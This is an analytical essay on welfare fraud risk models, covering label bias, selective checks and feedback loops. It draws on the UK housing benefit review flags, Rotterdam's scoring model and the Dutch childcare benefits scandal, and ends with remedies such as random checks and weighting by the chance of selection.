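The most demanding assumption is that the training data differ from claims in general only in the proportion that are irregular. Irregular claims in the data must resemble irregular claims in general, and the same goes for correct claims. If investigators mostly checked young single people, most of the correct claims in the data will be theirs, and changing the odds will not fix that. An agency can test the corrected scores on a random sample of claims. Of those with a corrected risk of about 9%, roughly 9% should turn out to be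 irregular.

### The British housing benefit flags

Britain's housing benefit reviews provide a large real-world test of this arithmetic. Councils pay Housing Benefit, which helps tenants with rent, and DWP scores every claim for them each month. It marks the 400,000 highest-scoring claims for a full review, in which council staff check all the details and evidence. *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts the caseload at more than two million and the flagged share at roughly a sixth.

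DWP based the scheme on a 2019 pilot in 16 councils. In *A9/2020* (2020), a circular to council staff, the department reported that 64% of reviews of high-risk claims had changed the award, against 22% for medium-risk claims, and concluded that the model was a good predictor. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) gives figures from normal use, which DWP released to Big Brother Watch under freedom of information law. Reviews found something wrong in only 37% of the claims the model flagged in 2020–21, 34% in 2021–22 and 37% in 2022–23, so about two thirds of flagged claims were in order.

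The headline figure of 200,000 is probably too low as a count of people wrongly flagged. Big Brother Watch counts almost 380,000 people with correct awards whom the system flagged over three years, and gives 200,000 as the excess over what the pilot had led DWP to expect. If about 36% of reviews found a problem, there must have been about 590,000 reviews to produce 380,000 wrong flags. At the 68% hit rate that Big Brother Watch quotes for the pilot, the same number of reviews would have produced about 190,000 wrong flags, leaving an excess of about 190,000.

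The reported cost supports the same conclusion. The Guardian put spending on checks that saved no money at about £4.4 million. DWP paid councils £21.43 per review, so £4.4 million covers about 205,000 reviews. All 380,000 reviews would have cost about £8.1 million.

The pilot had 64 right flags for every 36 wrong ones, or odds of 1.78 to 1. In normal use the odds were 37 to 63, or 0.59 to 1, a third of the pilot's. If the model told irregular claims from correct ones as well as before, the odds that any given claim was irregular must have fallen by about two thirds, as they would if the share of irregular claims fell from 30% to 12%. A weaker model, or a combination of the two, would also explain the drop. DWP told The Guardian that it could not comment before the general election.

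Two features of the scheme probably lowered the hit rate. Councils could skip claims they had reviewed in the past 12 months and move down the list, so they reviewed some people with lower scores than the quota suggests. The quota also stays at 400,000 while the number of Housing Benefit claims shrinks, as DWP explained to councils in *A5/2022* (2022). If 6% of claims were irregular, the hit rate could be at most 36% with 2.4 million claims and 30% with 2 million.

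The same circular describes a more basic reason for wrong flags. The model predicts that a claim is likely to change, which DWP told councils is different from predicting an overpayment. A tenant who moves often and reports every move on time would get a high score and have nothing to correct. People in supported housing scored high because their claims were two to three times as likely to end. Councils replied that housing providers already told them about those changes, and DWP let them choose other cases.

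Not every recorded hit was an overpayment. DWP's *Appendix A*, a set of answers to councils' questions, allows staff to record a benefit increase as an outcome, so some hits are people who had been getting too little. Councils could also count a review as successful if the claimant did not respond and the council ended the claim. If a claimant moved to Universal Credit during a review, staff were to assume that the review had caused the change. The share of flagged people who had been overpaid was therefore lower than 37%, but the published rates don't show how much lower.

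A simple rule that used no score did better than the model. In 2019 councils also reviewed 72,000 claims from self-employed people whose declared earnings had not changed for over a year, and 75% of those reviews changed the award. Self-employed earnings rarely stay the same for a year, so the rule picked out a group with a very high base rate.

In 2026–27 the scheme seems to select by category as well. Cheshire East Council's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* says DWP has asked the council to review all standard pension-age claims from people who do not get Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners. When a council checks a whole category, the hit rate equals the category's base rate and the lift is 1. The results would at least provide a base rate for judging any later attempt to score those claims.

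### Are low hit rates acceptable if checks are mild?

Agencies can reply that a wrong flag does little harm if it only leads to a form, and that a model finds each irregular claim with fewer checks on people who have nothing to correct. At a base rate of 2%, random selection would take 50 checks to find one irregular claim, 49 of them on people with nothing to correct. The example model needs about seven, six of them on people with nothing to correct.

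That second argument holds only if the agency makes fewer checks once it has a model. If it still makes 1,140 checks, it would check about 1,117 people with correct claims under random selection and 980 with the model, a reduction of only 12%. The benefit is then almost entirely that the agency finds more irregular claims, which may be a good reason to use a model but is a separate one.

The Department for Work and Pensions reports a median delay of one day for advance requests that its model flags and staff then approve. That is short, but up to half of those people may have waited more than a day, and they had asked for an advance because they could not wait for their first payment.

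Councils in the pilot reported that a Housing Benefit review took an average of 24 minutes of staff time. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells claimants that being selected does not mean they are under suspicion, but that the council will suspend their claim if they have not completed the review within a month. The review is therefore a minor burden for people who open their post, understand it and can find the documents, but others could have their claims suspended.

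The evidence on harm is mixed. An inquiry by the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, looked at algorithms at a sample of 11 councils and found no evidence of harm or financial loss to claimants, as quoted in the Guardian. Big Brother Watch says thousands of people had their benefit suspended or ended because they did not answer a review in time. It doesn't say how many of them were still entitled, which we would need to know to judge how harmful the checks were.

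DWP's recording rules make it harder to count the flagged people who did nothing wrong, because a tenant who was fully entitled to the benefit but lost it after missing a letter can be recorded as a correct flag. A council that records non-replies separately can follow up with those tenants to find out who was still entitled.

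## Checking where the training labels come from

A model trained on the results of Britain's housing benefit reviews would learn to pick out tenants who miss letters as well as those who were overpaid. Developers have to rely on what earlier investigators recorded about the people they chose to investigate, because they have no data on fraud itself.

An agency wants to know the rate of irregular claims among all claimants in a group, such as single parents in their thirties. Its records show the rate at which investigators reported irregularities among the members of that group who were selected for a check. The two rates match only if selection had nothing to do with whether a claim was irregular and the investigators got the outcome right. This commonly goes wrong in four ways, and an auditor can look for each of them in the data.

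### No outcome for people nobody checked

Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are recorded only for the people someone selected. This does little harm if the agency picked those people at random, but most agencies also pick people based on tips and hunches.

Suppose 21% of men and 21% of women on welfare have an irregularity, and investigators find irregularities in 65% of the cases that start with a tip. The agency has checked 1,000 men, mostly at random, and 1,000 women, mostly after tips.

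| | Random checks | Checks after a tip | Irregular cases found | Share irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 200 | 168 + 130 = 298 | 30% |
| Women | 200 | 800 | 42 + 520 = 562 | 56% |

A model trained on these 2,000 cases would rate women as almost twice as risky as men, although irregularities are equally common in both groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* warns of the same effect in Rotterdam, where investigations also began in several ways.

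An auditor can find this fault if the data include how each investigation began. In the example, the random checks alone give 21% for both sexes. Without that information, the next best test is to compare the people in the training data with all claimants, one characteristic at a time. If a group is nearly absent from the training data, its scores are largely guesswork.

The usual test of a model won't expose the problem, because the test cases come from the same investigations as the training cases. Rotterdam's developers set aside some of the past investigations and checked whether the patterns they had found also held there, according to a government answer in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021). In the example, the cases set aside would contain the same surplus of women with a tip against them, so the model would seem to be right about women.

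### Counting the uninvestigated as honest

Gemeente.nu, a Dutch trade outlet for local government, reported that Rotterdam had trained its model only on recipients it had re-examined and that using data on all recipients would have been more correct. Doing so is difficult because the other recipients have no recorded outcome. Developers who include them have to assign a label, and the easy choice is "no fraud".

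Helwegen, Louizos and Forré (2020), in *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models*, used Dutch welfare data from Statistics Netherlands. They labelled anyone who had received a claim to repay unlawful welfare as 1 and everyone else as 0. Their sample of 94,274 people was split about evenly between the two labels. They acknowledged that some people labelled 0 should have been labelled 1. If one in ten of the roughly 47,000 people labelled 0 had an undiscovered overpayment, about 4,700 labels would be wrong.

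Standard models agreed with these labels about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels record what municipalities had found, so a model that correctly flagged someone with an undiscovered overpayment would be scored as wrong.

The larger problem is that such a label mixes the risk of an irregularity with the chance of a check:

share labelled 1 = share checked × share of those checked found irregular

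Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 recipients, 100 of whom have irregular claims. The city checks 400 people at random in the first and finds 40 irregular claims, and checks 100 at random in the second and finds 10. If the training data labels everyone who wasn't checked as 0, meaning no irregularity, the first neighbourhood looks four times as risky, at 4% against 1%. If the data includes only the people who were checked, the rate is 10% in both.

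Helwegen and colleagues wanted to keep ethnicity from unfairly influencing predictions. With these labels, a link between ethnicity and the outcome could come from people's circumstances, municipalities' choices about whom to check, or both. The researchers noted that correcting a difference is easier to justify when it comes from how the data arose than when it exists in the population, but their labels aren't enough to tell which is the case.

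This fault is the easiest of the four to detect. An auditor compares the number of investigations the agency completed with the number of rows in the training data. If there are more rows than investigations, some of the labels did not come from an investigation.

### Mistakes and fraud under one label

Rotterdam avoided that fault, since everyone in its training data had been investigated. But its label "yes fraud" covered both deliberate and accidental breaches. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished WIRED and Lighthouse Reports article, explains that the law requires recipients to report even small changes in their finances and living situation immediately, and that many don't understand how. People who struggle with Dutch may well make more of these mistakes. A model trained on the combined label would then associate poor Dutch with "fraud", and an official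 who sees only the score couldn't tell that the association came from confusion about how to report changes.

The city replied that its checks were never about fraud. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), an answer to the city council, describes a re-examination as a periodic interview with an income adviser, who follows the same procedure however the person was chosen. According to the city, most findings were errors that needed correcting, and suspected fraud went to a separate investigation, which began with a concrete report and used no algorithm.

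This is a fair description of the procedure, but the city had not always presented the model that way. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team called its work "benefit fraud analytics" and listed a better chance of catching fraudsters among its aims. The distinction between a re-examination and a fraud investigation may also mean little to the person who gets the invitation. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, an independent committee's advice on the Rotterdam case, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) agreed that the two are formally separate but observed that recipients can take a re-examination as an accusation and find it stressful.

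An auditor can detect this fault by reading a random selection of files labelled "fraud" and counting how many contain any evidence of intent. If few do, the agency should call the label "irregularity" and describe the score as a risk of irregularity.

### Findings that rest on a caseworker's judgement

A "confirmed" case may never have come before a judge. Helwegen and colleagues call the people labelled 1 "convicted", but they were labelled 1 because a municipality demanded repayment. A recipient can object to such a demand. If she wins after the developers have copied the data, her label stays wrong unless someone updates it. Other labels, such as Amsterdam's "investigation worthy", are even further from a proven offence.

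In Rotterdam, caseworkers' opinions also shaped the inputs. According to the Pulitzer Center article, 54 of the model's 315 inputs came from subjective assessments, such as whether someone could cope with setbacks. For a comment field, the software recorded only whether the caseworker had written anything, so "Shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score as its opposite. If caseworkers who distrust a certain kind of person write more about them and also judge their claims more harshly, part of the pattern the model finds in the data will come from the caseworkers' distrust.

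An auditor can give a second caseworker the same files without the first one's conclusion and see how often the two agree. Agencies can also count how many findings they reversed after an objection and check whether the training data still contain the original labels for those cases.

### How Rotterdam built its model

The consultancy Accenture helped build the first version of Rotterdam's model, and the city took over development in 2018.

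The project team started with the results of investigations from 2015. For a very large share of the characteristics, those files held only values recorded after the investigation. This is a serious flaw because an investigation can change those values. Someone who loses their benefit, for example, has a lower income afterwards, so a model could learn to predict the outcome from changes that the outcome caused. The team found that without these characteristics it had too little information to do better than random selection. It therefore requested older records and received 44 poorly documented tables covering about 80,000 people. Helwegen and colleagues guarded against the same problem by using characteristics from before January 2015 and only irregularities established after that month.

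The city could not explain some of the inputs. For example, about half the people in the training data had the code 0 for their native language, and when the journalists asked what it meant, the city did not know.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) showed that adding inputs to a model can make it worse when the training label is only a stand-in for what one wants to predict. In its example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Yet a model trained to predict arrests will rate that person as the greater risk if it uses neighbourhood as an input, because police there will go on arresting more people. Leaving out the neighbourhood makes the model worse at predicting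 arrests but better at predicting offences.

The same could happen in welfare if a city has repeatedly checked certain neighbourhoods and the model uses both the neighbourhood and past findings. We would need reliable outcomes to know whether it happened in Rotterdam, so a developer has to explain why each input belongs in the model as well as show its effect on the test results.

The city tested its model in a 2017 pilot before adopting it. Staff investigated 151 high-scoring recipients and a randomly chosen control group. They counted a hit whenever an investigation led to the benefit ending or to a demand for repayment.

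| | High-scoring group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| All hits | about 40% | 30% |
| Benefit ended | 22% | 9% |
| Repayment only (the difference) | about 18% | 21% |

The project team concluded that the model worked, and the difference in benefits ended was statistically significant. But the last row suggests the model had no advantage in finding overpayments among people who stayed on benefit. All of its gain came from benefits that ended. A benefit can end because someone hid a job or because their circumstances changed and they no longer qualify. The British housing benefit model had a similar weakness, since it predicted which claims would change. The 40% is based on 151 cases, so its margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

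### Who was in the training data

The version from 2020 and 2021, which journalists later examined, was trained on data from 12,707 people the city had investigated. Some had been picked at random, some had been reported in anonymous tips, and some were part of themed investigations, in which the city checked a whole category of people, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

Investigators had found an irregularity in about half of the 12,707 cases, but in only about 21% of recipients they checked at random. Unless the developers had discarded some correct cases to balance the data, the tips and themed investigations must have found irregularities in well over half of their cases. So how a person came to be investigated strongly predicted the outcome, and any characteristic more common among people who attracted tips would have looked like a sign of fraud. The city declined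 to give details of how it had selected the people in the data.

Rotterdam's training data included only 52 people under 27. That age group made up about 6.9% of the city's welfare recipients, so a proportionate dataset would have had about 880. Age still had nearly three times the influence of the next most important input, and younger people got higher scores. In the journalists' tests, changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.56.

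The model's sample of under-27s was too small to be of any use, as the Pulitzer Center article concludes, but that doesn't explain the whole effect of age. Scores fell steadily with age, and the model had data on more than 12,600 older people from which to learn that pattern. Decision trees divide people at cut-off points, so a 22-year-old may share a branch with people of 30 or 35 and get a score that mostly reflects their outcomes. The model in effect scored the youngest recipients as if their risk were the same as that of the next youngest, or higher.

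The developers could have counted each of the 52 as 17 people to restore the proportions, but the estimate would still have depended on 52 cases. If half of them were irregular, the margin of error would be almost 14 percentage points either way. The way the city chose those 52 for investigation could also have biased the estimate. The only real remedy was to check more young people at random. An appendix to the city's 2018 report compares the people it investigated with the rest, so the city knew the two groups might differ.

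### What the journalists tested

Rotterdam refused to give Lighthouse Reports the training data, citing privacy. It sent charts of each input instead, and the journalists found that the files behind the charts contained the training records, without names or addresses. The city later confirmed that it had released these by accident. After months of negotiation, it also handed over the model, which no other agency had done.

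The journalists could therefore run the model. To test the effect of sex, they made two copies of the training data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. They classed people as high-risk if they scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of the original data. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be classed as high-risk when nothing else differed. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be classed as high-risk as people with good Dutch.

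The measured disparity for parents depended heavily on the comparison method. In the original data, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of about 1.7. When the journalists changed only whether someone had a child, the factor for one child was 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other things that go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship.

Small effects could add up. The journalists started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th on a list of 30,000 where anyone above 27,000 risked investigation. Changing the sex to female raised the ranking by 4,542 places. Adding two children, a long relationship that had ended and trouble paying bills raised it by another 7,360, past the 27,000 threshold.

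These tests show which people the model scored higher, but not whether those scores were wrong. The city withheld the outcome labels, so the journalists could not calculate how often flagged women or flagged young people had done nothing wrong, or compare error rates between groups. Even with the labels, a fair comparison would have needed the random checks, which were not marked in the data.

The tests also had smaller limits. Some of the altered profiles were improbable, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The city retrained the model every year, so the results apply fully only to the last version, although about 70% of its inputs had been in the 2017–18 model. Retraining also raises the separate problem of feedback. When the journalists repeated their tests on artificial data, they got mostly similar results, with a partial exception for sex. Women still scored higher than men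 when all else was equal, but without that adjustment men were slightly more likely to be rated high-risk.

### What "50% better than random" meant

According to Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. If random checks find an irregularity in 21 of every 100 people, the model would find one in about 32 of every 100 people it flags. The other 68 would be investigated needlessly, compared with 79 under random selection. The city did not report this hit rate, which is calculated from the two published figures.

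The result depends on which group the city used for the comparison. If it used past investigations it had set aside, about half of which were irregular, a 50% improvement would mean 75 hits per 100 flags in that group. The model would then have tripled the odds of a hit, from 1:1 to 3:1. Tripling the real odds of 21:79 gives about 44 hits per 100 flags. This higher figure assumes that the model worked as well on ordinary recipients as on people who had attracted tips, which is doubtful.

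Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's ROC curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". Rotterdam's curve was barely above the line for pure chance, but 32 hits are still better than 21. The curve covers the whole ranking, so the model may have had some skill at the top of the list, where the city investigated, and almost none further down. Even at the top, there were about two wrong flags for every right one.

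Rotterdam argued that it could not check all its recipients within a year or two, and that scoring spared people with a low risk from being called in as often, according to a minister's answer to parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten* (2022). Scoring did reduce checks for people with low scores, but people with high scores and correct claims faced extra checks.

### Why the city suspended it

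In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that the model could produce biased results, for example because low literacy can stand in for ethnic origin. It also criticised the city for not evaluating whether its algorithms did better than older methods. Rotterdam at first defended the model. In June the government relayed to parliament the city's statement that an internal audit had found the developers careful about bias, and that the inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality.

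The inputs included sex, which Dutch equal treatment law protects. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of a list that a city alderman published in August 2021. Being a woman was the 19th most important of the 315 inputs. The city removed it that year, along with several inputs on Dutch proficiency and health, but kept age, number of children and length of the current relationship.

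The city says it changed the selection of inputs four times before it withdrew the model in 2021. It told Lighthouse Reports that its internal tests had found bias similar to what the journalists found, and that it had been unable to remove that bias. It also accepted that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background. Some accounts, including the chapter by van Schie and colleagues, say the city dropped the model in 2023 and credit the journalists. The city told its council that it last used the model in 2021, before the investigation was published, and had since paused work on a replacement.

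The city's fixes changed only the model's inputs. Dropping sex or language does not change who was in the training data or why investigators had checked them, so a model could still learn from the remaining inputs which kinds of people had been reported in tips. El Aazani and colleagues advised cities to combine profiling with random samples and criteria chosen by experts, to avoid tunnel vision.

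Random checks would also give a city cleaner labels, though not many. At Rotterdam's rate, 1,000 random checks produce about 210 irregular cases. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten such cases per input, so 210 cases would support a model with about 20 inputs, not 315.

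## Testing for a feedback loop and breaking it

Rotterdam retrained its model every year. When an agency retrains a model on the results of checks that the model itself prompted, this year's flags help to decide next year's. This is a feedback loop, and it has five steps:

1. The model scores all claims.
2. The agency flags the claims with the highest scores.
3. Investigators check the flagged claims and few or no others.
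4. Staff record what they find, so unchecked claims get no outcome.
5. Developers add the new outcomes to the training data and retrain the model.

Retraining can improve a model. If staff check many claims from one group and find little fraud, the next version should give that group lower scores. Whether the loop corrects a mistake or strengthens it depends on what developers count when they retrain the model, and on whether anyone checks claims with low scores.

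### Two groups with the same base rate

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 5% of the claims in each are irregular. An agency makes 1,000 checks a year and, for historical reasons, 600 fall on A and 400 on B. On average, staff will find 30 irregular claims in A and 20 in B, and the agency uses these results to divide up the next year's checks.

An agency could divide its checks between groups in proportion to the number of irregular claims found in each. Group A had 60% of those claims, so it gets 60% of the checks again, and staff again find 30 irregular claims in A and 20 in the other group. The gap never closes, so A seems to be the riskier group every year.

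It could instead move 100 checks a year to whichever group had more cases of fraud found. In the second year, group A gets 700 checks, which uncover 35 cases, compared with 15 in group B. By the fifth year, A gets every check.

The agency could instead allocate checks by the number of fraud cases found per check. That rate is 5% in both A (30 out of 600) and B (20 out of 400), so the agency would split the checks equally from the second year on.

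| Share of checks on group A | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to finds | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 100 more to the group with more finds | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| By finds per check | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These figures are averages. With 400 checks in B, staff could by chance find as few as 12 irregular claims or as many as 28. If they found 12, B's rate would look like 3%, and B would get fewer checks the next year even under the last rule. Later checks would correct this error only if there were still enough of them in B to estimate its true rate reliably.

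### What makes a loop run away

In a runaway loop the gap between groups keeps growing by itself. That takes a combination of conditions:

- The agency learns about irregularities almost entirely from checks that the scores prompted.
- Developers train on the number of finds in each group. Labelling unchecked claims "no fraud" has the same effect.
- A small lead in finds brings a much larger share of the checks, or the true rates differ a little.
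- New outcomes count for enough in the training data to move the scores.

Agencies that flag the top of a ranking easily meet the third condition, because group A can fill most of the top tenth even if its scores are only slightly higher on average.

Mathematicians study feedback loops with urn models. An urn holds balls of two colours, and the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines what happens next. Each draw also changes the mix of colours for later draws.

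Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used an urn of coloured balls to model a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the area. The officer goes to the area whose colour is drawn, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer's long-run split between them is random, with probabilities that depend on the starting counts. With 30 and 20 balls, as in the first year of the benefits example, the first area's final share would average 60% and fall between about 46% and 73% in 95 runs out of 100. More visits do not tend to move this share towards 50%.

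If the rates differ, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate, even when the rates are 10% and 11%. But this can take a very long time. Starting from ten recorded crimes in each area, and leaving chance aside, the area with the higher rate would get two thirds of the visits only after about 290,000 visits, or nearly three centuries for an agency making 1,000 checks a year. If a gap opens within a few years, a rule that sends most checks to the leading group is therefore a better explanation than a small difference in base rates.

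Discarding old records speeds up the feedback loop because each new find then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated police patrols in two areas of Oakland, California, that should have received 57% and 43% of the visits. The simulation discarded 1% of the records each day, and within 1,000 simulated days almost all visits went to the first area. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where police patrol, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

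Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, used an urn model of one person whom the courts score repeatedly. Everyone starts with a 50% chance of being rated high-risk, and each rating changes the chance of the next one. If each rating has little weight, a first high-risk rating raises the next chance to 52%, and after 15 assessments everyone is still near 50%. If each has a lot of weight, the first high-risk rating raises the chance to 92%, and people who started out identical end up near either 0% or 100%. A validation study that compares scores with outcomes once would miss this, because it looks at people after earlier ratings have affected them. Laufer's result is theoretical, and nobody has estimated how much one benefit check affects the next.

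### What carries over to benefits

Unlike the police in these models, a benefits agency knows how many claims it checked in each group, so it can calculate finds per check, which closed the gap in the example. A model trained only on checked claims does roughly this, since it estimates how often checking a given kind of claim leads to a finding. The urn model's runaway feedback applies to benefits mainly when developers use raw counts of finds or treat unchecked people as honest.

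Checks can also weaken the loop by correcting errors. In the urn model, finding crime does not reduce it, but a caseworker who corrects a claimant's income removes that error, so the next check may find nothing. This effect will vary, because claimants whose hours change every week may make the same kind of mistake again.

Laufer's model also applies where an agency's own actions become inputs. In the Dutch models for childcare and housing benefit, one input was the amount of benefit debt an applicant had. A check could create such a debt by leading to a demand for repayment. The debt could then raise the applicant's score and make another check more likely, which could lead to another demand. Removing nationality or sex from the inputs would not stop this loop.

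### Low scores that nobody tests

An agency that uses finds per check can still underestimate irregular claims in a group it never checks. Suppose a model estimates from a few old cases that 1% of claims in group B are irregular, when the true share is 5%. The agency checks only the claims with the highest scores, and none of them are from B. Retraining therefore adds no new cases from B, and the estimate stays at 1%. If the group has 10,000 claims, the model predicts 100 irregular ones when there are 500. The agency would not see this error in its reports, because the hit rate among flagged claims can still be high.

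The same agency would probably notice if the model overestimated B's rate instead. If the model put it at 10%, staff would check many claims from B and find half as many irregularities as predicted, and the next version would lower the estimate. Flagging corrects overestimates as long as staff record the outcomes correctly, but it never tests underestimates.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated a feedback loop with insurance claims. Each claim had two characteristics, each with a true weight of 1 in the chance of fraud. The model initially estimated a weight of 2 for the first and 1 for the second. When the simulated insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud, it picked claims with both characteristics at their maximum every time. The estimates settled on wrong values and stayed there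 through 1,000 investigations.

This happened because an insurer can learn only the sum of the two weights from claims with both characteristics. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 predict an 88% chance of fraud for these claims, as do the true weights. For a claim with only one characteristic, the true chance is 73%, but the wrong weights predict 82% if it has the first and 62% if it has the second. An insurer that never investigates claims with only one characteristic won't discover the error. When the simulated insurer picked claims at random, with higher-scoring claims more likely to be picked, its estimates settled on the true values. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this always works.

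### Did the Dutch childcare model reinforce itself?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Dienst Toeslagen's risk model gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher score. Amnesty International's influential report on the model, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), describes it as self-learning, meaning that it could change how it worked from experience, without programmers making the changes. The report warns of a "significant risk" that self-learning systems will amplify bias.

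That warning is about such systems in general. Amnesty did not compare the model's weights or selections from one year to the next, and it published in October 2021, a month before the government explained in detail how staff had trained the model.

The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, gave that explanation in a letter to parliament on 26 November. Staff built the model in 2013 from a set of indicators and from examples of correct and incorrect claims, most of which caseworkers had already assessed by hand. Later they added claims the model had selected and some they had picked at random. With each new batch, the software recalculated each indicator's weight.

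In a second letter, on 8 December, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) added that some of the 2013 examples came from the predecessor of the agency's fraud register. Staff also kept a watch list by hand, and every new claim or change from people on it went to manual review. Those review outcomes also went into the training data.

So the loop existed. The weights changed without anyone setting them by hand, as Amnesty described, although staff chose the indicators and supplied the examples. The published evidence doesn't settle whether the loop made the selection more skewed over time.

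According to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, the nationality indicator's influence shrank over the years because the model received more and more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality. This is the government's main evidence against a runaway loop, and it is what one would expect if the model had overestimated a group's risk and the checks then corrected it. Staff removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing benefit model after April 2019.

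A falling weight on the nationality indicator doesn't show that foreign applicants' scores fell, because the indicators worked in combination and others could take over the influence that nationality lost. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën told parliament that one indicator's effect on the score could not be traced over time. In April 2022 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) acknowledged that nationality had also entered the model through another indicator, the age of an applicant's citizen number. Someone who moved to the Netherlands as an adult would usually have a newer number than someone born there.

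The labels are a bigger problem for the idea of self-correction. Until October 2019 caseworkers applied the rules so strictly that they could reject a whole childcare claim because a parent had not paid a small part of the required contribution. Staff also wrongly corrected claims when parents did not send documents or when the agency failed to file them properly. If these cases went into the training data as incorrect claims, checks would have confirmed high scores that a fairer assessment would have contradicted. The model often treated a small parental contribution as a strong sign of error. The strict rule plausibly helped produce that pattern, but the letters don't contain the figures needed to test this.

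Among the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of 2019, people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with an income below €20,000 were over-represented. In a later government comparison, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 23% of the selected childcare applicants had a partner, against 86% of applicants in general. These figures don't show what caused the skew. Single parents may have made more mistakes, caseworkers may have judged them more harshly, or earlier selections may have produced more examples of them. To show that earlier selections reinforced the skew, analysts would have to compare selections year by year with the results of the random checks. The letters don't give the number of random checks.

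The Dutch State Secretary for Finance conceded that some bias in how the model worked and was used could not be ruled out, and that the agency had not thought enough about the model's output as a whole. The evidence supports much the same conclusion about the feedback loop.

A feedback loop can also involve two models, when one model's flags affect the other's training data. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) told parliament about a second childcare model. It predicts which parents will have trouble repaying money, so that staff can offer them help. Developers trained it on examples of large repayment demands and initially reused source data prepared for the risk model, but not the risk model's examples or weights. The training examples could still have included demands that resulted from the risk model's flags. The consequences are milder here because parents can refuse the help.

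### Replacing the trained model with fixed criteria

Dienst Toeslagen decided not to reuse the old examples for the risk model's successor. Instead, staff drew on their own experience to choose signs of possible error, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. The agency tested this approach on 500 housing benefit claims in 2021, and a second pilot followed.

Palmen-Schlangen (2025), in *Ingebruikname van het selectiemodel IGB-Huur*, told parliament that the new housing benefit model would go into use on 1 June 2025. By then it had only two criteria. One selects applicants who own the home they claim to rent, and the other selects those who have a relationship with someone at the same address who is missing from the claim. The criteria have no weights, and the model does not learn from its own results.

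The agency validated the two criteria on random samples, tested them statistically for bias and assessed their effects on human rights. Palmen-Schlangen reported that the criteria work effectively and do not select groups unfairly, but gave no sample sizes, hit rates or margins of error. Outsiders cannot tell from this how much better than chance the criteria are, or how many errors they miss.

Fixed criteria break the loop at the retraining step, but a version of it can return if managers add or drop criteria based on how many cases each one finds. The model also won't flag a new mistake that neither criterion covers, even if many tenants make it, so the agency would need to repeat the random samples regularly.

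### Random checks and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to check some claims at random every year, whatever their score. In the earlier example, 2% of 10,000 claims are irregular, and the agency checks 1,000 flagged claims, of which 14% turn out to be irregular. If it replaces 100 of these checks with random ones, it can expect to find 128 irregular claims instead of 140, and to check 12 more people who have done nothing wrong.

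That is a small drawback, but the sample would contain only about two irregular claims a year, so the agency would have to combine many years of results before it could retrain its model on them.

The US tax authority, the IRS, has used random checks on a much larger scale. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, report that the IRS audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year, although the number has been falling. It trains one of its main risk scores only on these audits and leaves out the returns that the score selected, which breaks the loop completely. But the audits check a return almost line by line, and critics object to the burden on people who filed correctly. Leaving out the targeted audits also wastes information, since Henderson and colleagues found that adding non-random data improved the predictions.

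### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

An agency can still use its targeted checks to estimate fraud in each group if it knows how likely each claim was to be selected. It divides each fraud case it finds by the claim's chance of selection. Suppose groups A and B from the first example have 10,000 claims each. The agency checked 600 claims in A and 400 in B, so each claim had a 6% chance of selection in A and a 4% chance in B. It found 30 fraud cases in A and 20 in B. The estimates are 30 / 0.06 = 500 cases in A and 20 / 0.04 = 500 in B, or 5% of each group, which matches the true rate.

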